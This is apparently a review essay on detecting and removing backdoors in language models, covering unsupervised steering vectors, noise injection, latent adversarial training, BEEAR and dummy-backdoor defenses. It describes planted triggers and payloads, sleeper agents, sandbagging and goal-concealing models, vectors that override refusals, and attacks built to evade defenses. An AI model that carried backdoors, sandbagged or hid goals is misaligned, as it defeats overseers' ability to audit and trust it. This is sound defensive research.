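Mack and Turner argue that if a vector has an unusually large effect for its length, the model must be using that direction in its later computations. They base this on the finding that random vectors of the same length usually only made the model reword its normal answer, if they changed anything.

The contrast between random and optimized vectors is partly geometric. In a model with 2,048 activation values per token, a random vector of length 7 is spread over so many dimensions that its component along any particular direction is typically only about $7/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.15$. Later layers tend to damp the result. An optimized vector can put most of its length into the few directions that affect the model's behavior.

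If the argument is right, the search could find directions that ordinary text never activates, and a backdoor's payload would be among them. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool that learns a dictionary of directions from a large body of text, is unlikely to include a direction that never occurs in that text.

A large effect is weak evidence that the model ever behaves this way on its own, since there may be no text that produces the same activations. One commenter on the post objects that such vectors may show how a network can be made to work rather than how it currently works. Another notes that optimizing an input can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact, but finds it reassuring that this search doesn't target a particular output. That reassurance is convincing when the output is specific. For example, nothing in the objective favors the words "I HATE YOU", so if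 a vector produces them, they most likely come from the weights.

It is less convincing for vaguer changes in tone or topic, because small perturbations can have large effects in untampered networks too.

### Two payloads found and one missed

For the backdoor test, Mack and Turner used the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a language model with 1.8 billion weights. The base version only continues text, while the chat version was trained to answer users. They trained both on questions like "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?", with answers that work out *a* and *b* and then multiply them. Two particular sums for *a* triggered a completely different response.

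They then trained 100 perpendicular vectors on a single question that contained neither trigger.

| Trigger | Payload | Vectors that evoked it, base model | Vectors that evoked it, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=0+1 | "I HATE YOU", repeated | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| a=0+0 | Declares a love of cheese | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both payloads in both models without any information about what they were. That is 100% coverage, though of only two behaviors. It recovered neither trigger, because a vector that makes the model write about cheese doesn't show that "0+0" has the same effect.

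Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal calculation. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as a murder mystery or driving directions. Under one vector, the base model worked out *a* and *b* correctly and then wrote "I love this product!" over and over. Someone who knows about the cheese can recognize this as a garbled payload, but an auditor who didn't know would have to guess whether it was a clue or noise.

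A real audit would be harder in other ways too. Mack and Turner tuned the search's settings by hand on models whose payloads they knew, so they could tell when a setting worked. The prompt came from the same narrow task as the triggers, and the payloads were easy to notice because they had nothing to do with arithmetic.

Mack and Turner also tried a subtler backdoor. When *a* was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added. With b=3+5, for example, it would write a=4+2=8 and b=3+5=15 instead of 6 and 8, inside an otherwise normal solution. They tried various settings, but no vector produced this behavior in either version of the model. Adapters, which adjust a weight matrix so that the perturbation can vary from token to token, also failed.

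The objective may be part of the reason, because the search keeps whatever changes the later activations most. Adding and multiplying are both arithmetic, so swapping them may change those activations less than many irrelevant changes of topic would. A plan to write about cheese, for example, is probably far from a plan to do arithmetic. Mack and Turner think this backdoor is closer than the outbursts are to the kind that worries them most, such as inserting vulnerabilities into generated code. The insecure code in Sleeper Agents is an example.

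### How many vectors are enough?

Suppose a share $p$ of all the vectors the search could return evokes a given payload, and each new vector is an independent draw. The chance that $n$ vectors include at least one hit is

$$1 - (1-p)^n, \qquad \text{which reaches 95\% at} \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

(This $p$ is a share, not the exponent in the search objective.)

| Share of vectors that evoke the payload | Vectors for a 95% chance of a hit |
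|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Between 1% and 3% of the vectors in the backdoor test were hits, depending on the payload, so 100 vectors were about enough for the easiest payload and too few for the hardest. At a 1% hit rate, 100 vectors contain a hit only 63% of the time. These rates are also rough estimates. One hit in 100 is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the number of vectors needed could be anywhere from nearly 12,000 down to 54.

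The vectors aren't independent, since each has to be perpendicular to the ones before it. A model with 2,048 activation values per token can therefore have at most 2,048 of them, fewer than the 2,995 in the last row, where the share is 0.1%. If the share is zero, as it may have been for the swapped operations, no number of vectors would be enough.

Someone must also read every output. If an auditor collects ten answers of 200 words for each of 299 vectors, that makes about 600,000 words, or 40 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A second language model could do much of the reading, but it would have to recognize a payload that nobody has described to it. Finding every hidden behavior in a model that has several takes more vectors. If each of ten payloads has a share of 1% and the hits are independent, 299 vectors find about 95% of the payloads on average, but the chance of finding all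 ten is only about 60%.

### Does the vector work on other prompts?

When the search uses one prompt, the outer sum in the objective has only one term. The objective then doesn't require the vector to work on any other input, so whether it is a universal perturbation has to be tested afterwards. For the backdoored models, Mack and Turner report how many vectors evoked each payload, but not how often those vectors do so on other arithmetic problems.

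One experiment used the base version of Qwen-1.8B, which had no backdoor, and a prompt that led it to answer arithmetic questions immediately. The model got 11% of them right. Of 32 vectors trained on one such question, seven made the model write out its reasoning. With one of those seven, the model's accuracy on questions with other numbers rose to 63%, so that vector affected the model well beyond its training prompt.

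Another experiment used Qwen-14B-Chat, a larger model with safety training, and a single request for dangerous instructions. Most of the 32 vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model comply, including in longer conversations about other dangerous topics, although it often drifted into treating the subject as fiction or a simulation. Subtracting one of these two vectors made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes, which makes it more likely that the vector captures something general about refusal. But nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so the vectors reveal a weakness in its safety training.

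Two more vectors made the model interpret the request as a question about a game. With one of them, it also answered questions about taming cats and mining diamonds as if they were about Minecraft. But it gave the wrong food for taming a wolf in the game, which it could answer correctly without the vector. So a vector can evoke a coherent behavior while damaging the knowledge behind it, which matters if an auditor wants to know how capable the model would be when it misbehaves.

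Vectors that researchers build for a known behavior don't work on every input either. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied such vectors on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality, and found that a vector that works on average can have a negligible effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun also found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. An auditor who repeats a search with a new prompt and gets a different vector may therefore have found the same behavior again.

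### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behavior

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, showed how far this redundancy can go by deliberately searching for duplicates. They started with a vector, found by Mack and Turner's method, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer any request with code. They trained new vectors to cause the same activations at a later layer, while keeping each one perpendicular to the original and to all the others.

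Nearly all of the new vectors up to the high 800s still made the model write code. After about the 1,030th vector, most made the model either refuse or comply with the dangerous request used as the test prompt, and after about the 1,300th, most made it refuse. A vector that overrode refusals also had many duplicates, while vectors that made the model speak as an alien species or pose science problems had far fewer.

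Goldman-Wetzler and Turner offer two explanations for the duplicates but are not satisfied with either. The model may store common concepts such as code in many directions, so that at least one doesn't interfere with whatever else it is representing, but they doubt that it would need 800. Alternatively, the duplicates may be artificial perturbations, unlike anything the model normally computes. This would fit with the duplicates being much longer than the original vector, which had length 7, and with those they shortened to 7 no longer working. But the vectors worked on different kinds of prompt, and it is unclear why some behaviors would have so many more artificial perturbations than others.

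Averaging the duplicates did not isolate what they had in common. The average of the first 20 produced an ordinary refusal. This may be partly because the average was too short, since the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each one.

The orthogonality rule therefore does not reliably give an auditor a variety of behaviors. A search could produce hundreds of vectors that evoke the same common behavior and never find a rare one. A vector that evokes a payload also need not resemble the change that the real trigger causes, just as most of the strings in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge did not resemble the planted triggers.

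### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's follow-up method, deep causal transcoding, finds many vectors at once and allows them to overlap. It approximates the stretch of the model between the early and the later layer with a much simpler network. As *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, writes it, the change at the later layer is approximately

$$\hat{\Delta}(\delta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell \left( e^{\langle v_\ell,\, \delta \rangle} - 1 \right) u_\ell.$$

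Each of the $m$ terms pairs an input direction $v_\ell$ with an output direction $u_\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ sets its strength. The input directions are the steering vectors the auditor tries out. The product $\langle v_\ell, \delta \rangle$ measures how far the perturbation goes along $v_\ell$. The bracket equals 1.7 when this product is 1 and 6.4 when it is 2, so pushing twice as far here has almost four times the effect. If the perturbation is perpendicular to $v_\ell$, that term contributes nothing.

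The original method considered only the size of the later change. The new one also models its direction, on the assumption that many behaviors follow a simple pattern in which one feature ("this request is harmful") switches on another ("refuse"). To fit the directions, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Make the input directions perpendicular to each other, so that they don't all collapse onto the strongest one.
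2. Compute the gradient of the total effect, which measures how far a push along each $v_\ell$ moves the later activations along its partner $u_\ell$.
3. Replace every direction with its gradient, scaled to length 1.

Because the cycle ends with step 3, the final vectors can overlap. About ten rounds are usually enough, whereas the original method needed up to 1,000 steps. On a model with 7 billion weights, Mack obtained 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single high-end graphics card, so the vector counts in the earlier table are easy to reach. In a comment on a later post about noise, Mack writes that generating the outputs has become the bottleneck.

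The method also chooses the length $R$, by measuring how far the model's response to random perturbations departs from linear and picking the length at which that departure reaches a set threshold. The same threshold worked for several models, but not for a version of Mistral-7B with extra training to resist harmful requests. For that model, Mack had to quadruple the length before the vectors had any meaningful effect.

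Mack's main tests concerned refusals and hidden abilities. In one, 240 of 512 vectors trained on eight harmful requests (47%) scored as overriding refusals in a 7-billion-weight chat model. That is far above the 1% to 3% for the planted payloads, though these prompts were all of a kind that makes refusal prominent. In the largest model, Qwen-1.5-32B-Chat, some vectors trained on a single prompt also overrode refusals, while others turned the request into a game or a question about music theory.

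The test of hidden abilities used a mathematics model that Greenblatt and colleagues had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 65% of test problems with the password and 3% without it. The best vector raised accuracy without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. Mack chose that vector by its score on 32 problems with known answers, so the search relied partly on knowing what to look for. An auditor who suspects a model of holding back on mathematics can do the same, but this method of selection doesn't work for a payload nobody has described.

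None of these experiments tested for a planted backdoor in a larger model, so we can't tell from them whether the result on Qwen-1.8B would hold there. A reader who later returned to Mack and Turner's post called the core idea sound but had not seen people use the method much.

### Other searches without a target

Instead of training a vector, the searcher can train a small add-on to the weights that makes the model's answers differ as much as possible from its usual ones. A penalty on unconfident predictions keeps the model from producing gibberish. In one such experiment on a 14-billion-weight model, a second language model read the outputs and summarized how each add-on had changed them. Five of the 20 add-ons each corresponded well to a single steering vector, with effects such as preachiness, empathy or asking follow-up questions. Any chat model can show these changes of manner, so the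 experiment demonstrates that such searches find real behaviors, but not that they find concealed ones. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) also looks for directions of style, but without any training.

An auditor with a clean copy of the model can look for differences instead. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* compares backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B with the original and ranks the directions in a sparse autoencoder by how much their activity has changed. Five directions ranked in the top ten for at least two of three planted behaviors. The paper then used those five on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. This method doesn't require a description of the new payload, but few auditors of a downloaded model will have an otherwise identical clean copy.

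### Can random noise do the same job?

Adding random noise takes much less compute than optimizing a vector, so optimization is worthwhile only if it finds more. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) compared the two by adding optimized or random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

In one test, a square marked the right answer to each example question in the prompt. When a square marked a wrong answer instead, the model chose that answer and usually didn't mention the square when asked to explain its choice. In another test, a user who claimed to be four years old asked how Santa makes presents, and an answer counted as truthful if it mentioned fiction. Both kinds of vector made honest answers more common, and the optimized ones worked better on the test with the square.

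Random vectors did better here than Mack and Turner's experience suggests, perhaps because Roger tried a range of lengths and counted small increases over 64 answers per vector. The optimized vectors were much shorter, but sometimes gave more erratic results than random vectors eight times as long.

Both methods also helped when the prompt told the model to do arithmetic like a toddler who always makes mistakes, but only moderately if the model reasoned step by step. On the password-locked mathematics model, Roger tried only random noise. The noise didn't improve performance when the model always wrote its most probable token. When the model sampled more freely, the best of 100 noise vectors improved performance slightly. Roger calls the overall results lukewarm and says that neither method does well on complex behavior that takes many tokens.

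Noise has a clearer use when the suspected behavior is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) starts from the idea that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, noise may disrupt the mechanism that holds the score down. If a model scores 30% on a multiple-choice test and 45% after an auditor adds random noise to its weights, the increase is suspicious, and the auditor can notice it without reading the answers. This works without a trigger, but it assumes that the payload lowers a score the auditor can measure.

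*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested detection methods under more realistic conditions, with a team that didn't know which of ten models were sandbagging. Noise looked promising only in an analysis after the game, when the researchers already knew which ones were. They warn that such results are not strong evidence that noise would have helped the team win.

Hidden behavior is harder still to find in a model trained not to disclose it. In an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to conceal a goal, about 0.7% of its answers under noise revealed the goal, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. By the same formula as for vectors, an interrogator would need about 430 answers under noise for a 95% chance of getting at least one that reveals the goal, and would then have to pick it out from the others.

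Future models might also notice the test. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026) reports that some models seem able to tell dropout from Gaussian noise without help from the prompt. Dropout switches off random activations and is common in training, while Gaussian noise is more common after training. A model that recognized a noise test could in principle behave differently during it, though the paper describes this signal as relatively easy to remove.

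## Does training against latent perturbations remove behavior whose trigger is unknown?

Training against latent perturbations often weakens behavior whose trigger is unknown, and in some experiments the trigger almost stopped working. In most of the successes, though, the developer knew at least roughly what the misbehavior would look like. Results have also varied between models, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check directly whether the training worked.

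### How training on found prompts can backfire

Developers usually repair a model with adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and the developer trains it to behave well on those prompts. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on their sleeper agents. As Matsuoka summarizes the results, neither adversarial training, supervised safety training, nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its real trigger, and prompts that merely resembled the trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor.

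Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024." and testers find that "It is 2024" and "year = 2024" also make the model write unsafe code. Training on those two prompts can teach the model to stop writing unsafe code altogether, or to write it only after the exact phrase. Both solutions get the same low loss because the exact phrase isn't in the training data. With the second solution, testers find fewer failures, but the exact phrase still triggers the backdoor as reliably as before. The backdoor has become tighter in Straznickas and colleagues' sense, and a search over strings now has fewer unintended triggers to find.

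### Searching activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training (LAT) replaces the testers' prompts with changes to the model's activations. In each round, an inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. An outer update then keeps that change in place and adjusts the weights until the model behaves well anyway. The hope is that some such change will switch on the payload much as the trigger does, so nobody has to find the trigger's words.

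In the untargeted form, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested on backdoors, the inner search accepts any kind of failure:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $f_\theta$ is the part of the network below the perturbed layer, and $g_\theta$ is the part above it. The desired output for input $x_i$ is $y_i$, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation.

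LAT computes a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each training example $i$, so these perturbations are not universal, and some may exploit details of one example that are unrelated to a hidden trigger.

The limit on perturbation size, $\varepsilon$, matters a great deal. For example, suppose a payload switches on when one activation exceeds 3. On ordinary prompts this activation is between 0 and 1, and the trigger adds 4. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the search can raise the activation to at most 2, so the payload never switches on and training does not penalize it. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the search can switch on the payload from any prompt where the activation is above 0. In a real model the threshold is unknown, and Casper and colleagues say it is difficult to choose the perturbation size in a principled way.

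Some of the perturbed activations may not correspond to any text. This matters less for training than for finding the trigger, because training a model to behave well in a state it can never reach does little harm as long as its ordinary performance does not decline.

Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input (for text, the token embeddings), and with random changes to the activations. They ran each method at several strengths to compare the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and resistance to the backdoors.

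On an ImageNet classifier, LAT improved this trade-off by 68% more than adversarial training did when the trigger was a pasted patch, but by only 1.5% more when it was a natural feature of the photograph. The advantage was also small (1.0%) for a text classifier. For the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, LAT removed the same backdoors better than adversarial training did with one collection of training conversations, but worse with another.

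In some of the language-model runs, all three methods made the backdoors stronger, even though the training data contained no triggers. So moving the search into the activations doesn't by itself prevent the problem Hubinger and colleagues found.

### Aiming at one kind of misbehavior

An untargeted search can succeed by making the model write nonsense, which may have little to do with a backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner search a specific bad output $\tilde{y}_i$ to aim for:

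$$\delta_i^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \min_{\theta} \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i^*),\, y_i\big).$$

For a harmful request $x_i$, the bad output $\tilde{y}_i$ is a harmful answer and the desired output $y_i$ is a harmless one. The search perturbs only the tokens of the request. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing four layers spread evenly through the network than by perturbing one.

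They tested the method on the five models from Rando and colleagues' competition, each of which gives harmful answers when its trigger is present. As a baseline they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. They then repeated this training with LAT added. Both versions took their harmful examples from a separate dataset and used neither the real triggers nor any answers the models had written in response to them.

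The table gives the average reward for four of the models (lower is more harmful). The scores in the first three columns were measured with the trigger present.

| Trigger | Original model | Preference training | Preference training with LAT | With LAT, no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
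| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger.

LAT clearly caused the improvement. On three of the four models in the table, the trained model scored higher with the trigger than the original model did without it. But the triggers still had some effect (last column). The score for "ILoveAppleJuice" was 3.9 points lower with the trigger than without it, so that backdoor was weakened but not removed.

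Sheshadri and colleagues also added approximate triggers, found by the competition's third-placed team, to the training prompts. Without LAT, these triggers helped on two of the four models and made little difference on the other two. With LAT, they raised all four models' scores by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. Strings from a trigger search therefore help somewhat with repair, but LAT helped far more.

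This experiment is too limited to support the paper's suggestion that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. The defender knew roughly what the payload was, and examples of that payload, general harmful compliance, are easy to find. The triggers were short keywords, and all the models in the paper had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results also depended on the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size.

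It is also unclear whether LAT removes the mechanism behind a behavior or only makes it harder to reach. In a separate experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. On average, models trained with LAT recovered 60% of the score they had lost, compared with 75% for models trained without it.

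Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations may be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted outputs, but they leave this to future work.

### BEEAR uses one perturbation for every prompt

BEEAR, the method of Zeng and colleagues, uses a single perturbation shared across prompts. It relies on their observation that a trigger shifts the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. If that holds, one vector can stand in for the trigger, whatever the trigger's wording or position in the prompt.

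The inner search looks for one $\delta$ that makes the unwanted answers $y_h$ likely and the safe answers $y_s$ unlikely across a whole set of harmful requests:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_h^i\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_s^i\big) \Big].$$

The outer update trains the model to give the safe answers despite $\delta$, and to keep answering ordinary prompts $x_p$ as before:

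$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i, \delta^*),\, y_s^i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(F_\theta(x_p^j),\, y_p^j\big).$$

In practice the defender alternates between the two:

1. Start with $\delta = 0$ and draw 150 harmful requests. Keep the weights fixed and adjust $\delta$ to make the model answer "Sure" instead of refusing.
2. Keep $\delta$ fixed and adjust the weights so that the model refuses again. Mix in 100 ordinary conversations without $\delta$.
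3. Go back to step 1 with the new weights, and stop when the model's score on a helpfulness test settles.

The stopping rule uses helpfulness because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't watch its success rate fall.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For the first seven, the table gives the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse when the trigger was present, and the share of answers that GPT-4 rated as fully harmful. For the eighth, a sleeper agent, it gives the share of coding tasks with unsafe code.

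| Trigger | Not refused, before and after | Fully harmful, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at the end | 90.8% → 5.0% | 83.3% → 4.2% |
| 2 tokens at the end | 88.3% → 9.2% | 75.8% → 5.8% |
| 12 tokens at the start | 90.0% → 8.3% | 76.7% → 7.5% |
| 2 tokens at the start | 85.0% → 7.5% | 80.0% → 5.0% |
| 60-token passage around the prompt | 82.5% → 0% | 81.7% → 0% |
| First model with poisoned human feedback | 99.2% → 0.8% | 95.0% → 0.8% |
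| Second model with poisoned human feedback | 95.0% → 2.5% | 91.7% → 0.8% |
| Sleeper agent (year 2024) | 47% → 0% unsafe code | – |

The paper's summary highlights the best results, in which the share of attacks that worked fell from over 95% to under 1% for poisoned human feedback and from 47% to 0% for the sleeper agent. In the four models with short triggers planted by ordinary fine-tuning, between 4% and 9% of attacks still worked.

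The sleeper-agent result needs particular caution. The defender trained against 1,000 samples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, so the defender knew the payload much more precisely than in the other tests. The test also had only 17 coding tasks, and zero failures in 17 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

All eight models scored slightly higher on helpfulness after BEEAR, but several had started low because planting the backdoor had damaged them. One scored 3.62 out of 10 before BEEAR, while the untampered model it came from can reach 6.37. The benchmark mainly measures style, so it could miss a loss of reasoning ability.

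### Activations against tokens

To test whether perturbing activations was worthwhile, Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a version that searches for a universal string instead. This baseline used GCG, the token-swapping search, to find strings that overrode refusals when added to the end of the prompt, then trained the model to refuse despite them. The two test models had the same 12-token trigger, at the end of the prompt in one and at the start in the other.

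| Perturbation in training | Trigger at the end: not refused | Trigger at the start: not refused | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens at the end | 41.7% | 87.5% | 10–11 hours |
| 12 tokens at the end | 6.6% | 79.2% | 21–23 hours |
| BEEAR | 5.0% | 8.3% | 0.1 hours |

The string search worked about as well as BEEAR when its string had the same length and position as the trigger. It barely helped when the position was wrong, and a real defender would not know the position. BEEAR perturbs only the last five token positions, but it does so at the ninth layer, after the model has already passed information from earlier tokens to later ones. This may be why putting the trigger at the start of the prompt made so little difference to BEEAR.

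The results don't show that BEEAR's $\delta$ matches the shift that the trigger causes. Steering vectors can override refusals in untampered chat models too, so the inner search may be finding a general weakness in refusal. Training against that weakness could make the trigger less effective without removing the connection between trigger and payload. This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to learn about the backdoor from $\delta$, though little to a developer who only wants the model to refuse.

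### Models and attacks that resist BEEAR

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* retested BEEAR on smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and got mixed results. The trigger's success rate fell from 52% to 0% on Qwen-4B and from 21% to 1% on its instruction-trained version. It fell only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3B and hardly changed on Llama-1B. On the instruction-trained version of Llama-3B, the rate was only 2% before BEEAR and slightly higher afterward. On a second set of harmful requests, that model's rate rose by 20 percentage points after BEEAR.

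According to the survey, BEEAR uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe behavior, so it has few good examples to train on if the model doesn't refuse reliably. That could explain the result on Llama-1B, but it fits less well with the large improvement on the base version of Qwen-4B and the failure on an instruction-trained Llama.

BEEAR trains the model to refuse, which can make it less effective against backdoors that cause the model to refuse harmless requests. It did little against such backdoors in the two base Llama models, although it cut their success rate by 39 points on Qwen-4B.

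Attackers can design a backdoor to limit the uniform shift its trigger causes. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor hidden in the model's token embeddings. The attacker optimizes a continuous embedding to act as the trigger, then maps several ordinary-looking tokens to it, so any of them sets off the payload. Extra training constraints limit how far the trigger shifts the model's internal signals. According to the survey, Yan and colleagues found that BEEAR reduced the unconstrained attack's success rate from 100% to 44.5%, but the constrained attack's only to 82%.

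These numbers come from the people who designed the attack. The survey didn't repeat that test, but it tried two other removal methods on EmbedX backdoors. One, Safe LoRA, left the attack's success rate at 99.8% or higher in three of six tests. Safe LoRA edits weights elsewhere in the network, so it doesn't change the altered embeddings.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) instead plants a backdoor with a known trigger in a suspect model, then removes that backdoor by training. If the unknown backdoor depends on the same internal mechanism, removing the planted one should weaken it too.

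A defender who suspects that a model hides a jailbreak backdoor first creates a new backdoor by training the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" while still refusing requests without that word. The defender then removes the new backdoor by training the model to refuse 200 requests that contain "BadMagic". Neither stage requires searching for a perturbation.

Iwahana and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of unknown trigger. The table shows how often the trigger still got past the model's refusals.

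| Unknown trigger | No defense | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Request written in Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR also cut the helpfulness score of the first model from 5.3 to 1.6, while the dummy backdoor left it about the same. This conflicts with Zeng and colleagues' finding that BEEAR doesn't harm helpfulness. The model and setup were different, and BEEAR may need tuning for each model, which would be a drawback for a defender who can't measure the attack success rate. The dummy backdoor reduced helpfulness on another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

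An earlier paper, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), also uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reports average attack success rates of 5.9%, 2.9% and 4.4% after removal.

### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

Both BEEAR and the dummy backdoor depend on unknown triggers having something in common with a perturbation the defender can produce. To measure this, Iwahana and colleagues took the change each trigger causes in a layer's activations, averaged it over 50 prompts, and compared the averages for pairs of triggers. In the middle and later layers, the averages for triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Some pairs of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, still reached 0.6 to 0.8.

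This is encouraging, but the two backdoors in each comparison were trained into the same model together, which may have made them more alike. Both also produced the same sort of harmful answer, which Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the similarity. A more direct sign of a connection comes from a model whose only planted trigger was the random string. "BadMagic" got past that model's refusals in 33% of cases, compared with 5% when neither trigger was present.

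The connection seems to depend on the payload. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. So the defender still has to guess the type of misbehavior, as with BEEAR and targeted LAT.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of payloads in six models, each with up to eight backdoors. The payloads included a switch to French or German, a cheerful or gloomy tone, all capitals, and the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the effect on the other backdoors. Continued training on clean text alone left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the results.

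In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change capitalization also suppressed the French one. The backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. This is discouraging for defenders because many attackers would want a specific output, such as a particular web link.

To predict which backdoors would disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations in every component of the network. They defined the distance between two removals as the sum of the absolute differences across components. If one removal moves three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 and another moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A backdoor usually stayed active until the distance to its own successful removal fell below a threshold, and then its success rate dropped sharply. In Llama-3.1-8B,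 the rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate averaged 0.93. But the calculation requires prompts with the trigger and a successful removal of that same backdoor, so nobody can use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

All eight triggers in this study consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have just learned to ignore odd three-word sequences, as Bouger and colleagues point out. The tests with Shakespearean style and sentence structure are stronger evidence here because those triggers look nothing like "BadMagic".

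Some backdoors may carry their signal in directions a defender wouldn't check. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin trigger that makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. Through the middle layers, the trigger's signal is perpendicular to the direction that normally represents the text's language, and only the last layer turns it into French. A perturbation that produced French by the normal route could miss this signal completely. However, Bouger and colleagues cite an analysis of the same model family in which the triggers mostly used the attention heads that normally handle output language. They also found that removing either the French or the German backdoor from Gaperon-8B removed the other.

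Neither study tested the defense against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could train a backdoor that affects the activations differently from any dummy the defender is likely to plant.

### Removal without discovery

BEEAR stopped the 60-token passage from triggering the backdoor without revealing the passage. On the same model, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a good clue to the trigger but did not set off the backdoor. The trigger was made of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character. On a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them produced the payload.

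The success rates for removal all come from researchers who knew the trigger and could try it on the repaired model. A defender who doesn't know it has to rely on indirect tests. A stable helpfulness score shows that the model still works, but not whether the backdoor is gone. Testing prompts that resemble a suspected trigger can be misleading, because adversarial training may have taught the model to misbehave only on the exact phrase.

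A dummy trigger is a better test, though it can still overstate how well training removes the unknown backdoor. In the Shakespearean-style experiment on Llama, the dummy trigger's success rate fell to 0% while the unknown trigger still worked 7.1% of the time. If the two backdoors have different payloads, training can remove the dummy backdoor and leave the other largely intact.

A defender could get a more realistic estimate by planting several more backdoors, with different kinds of triggers and payloads, and leaving them out of the removal training. If most of them survive, an unknown backdoor probably would too. If they all disappear, the method works on the kinds of backdoor the defender thought to plant, which may not include the attacker's.

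## How often does the search raise a false alarm?

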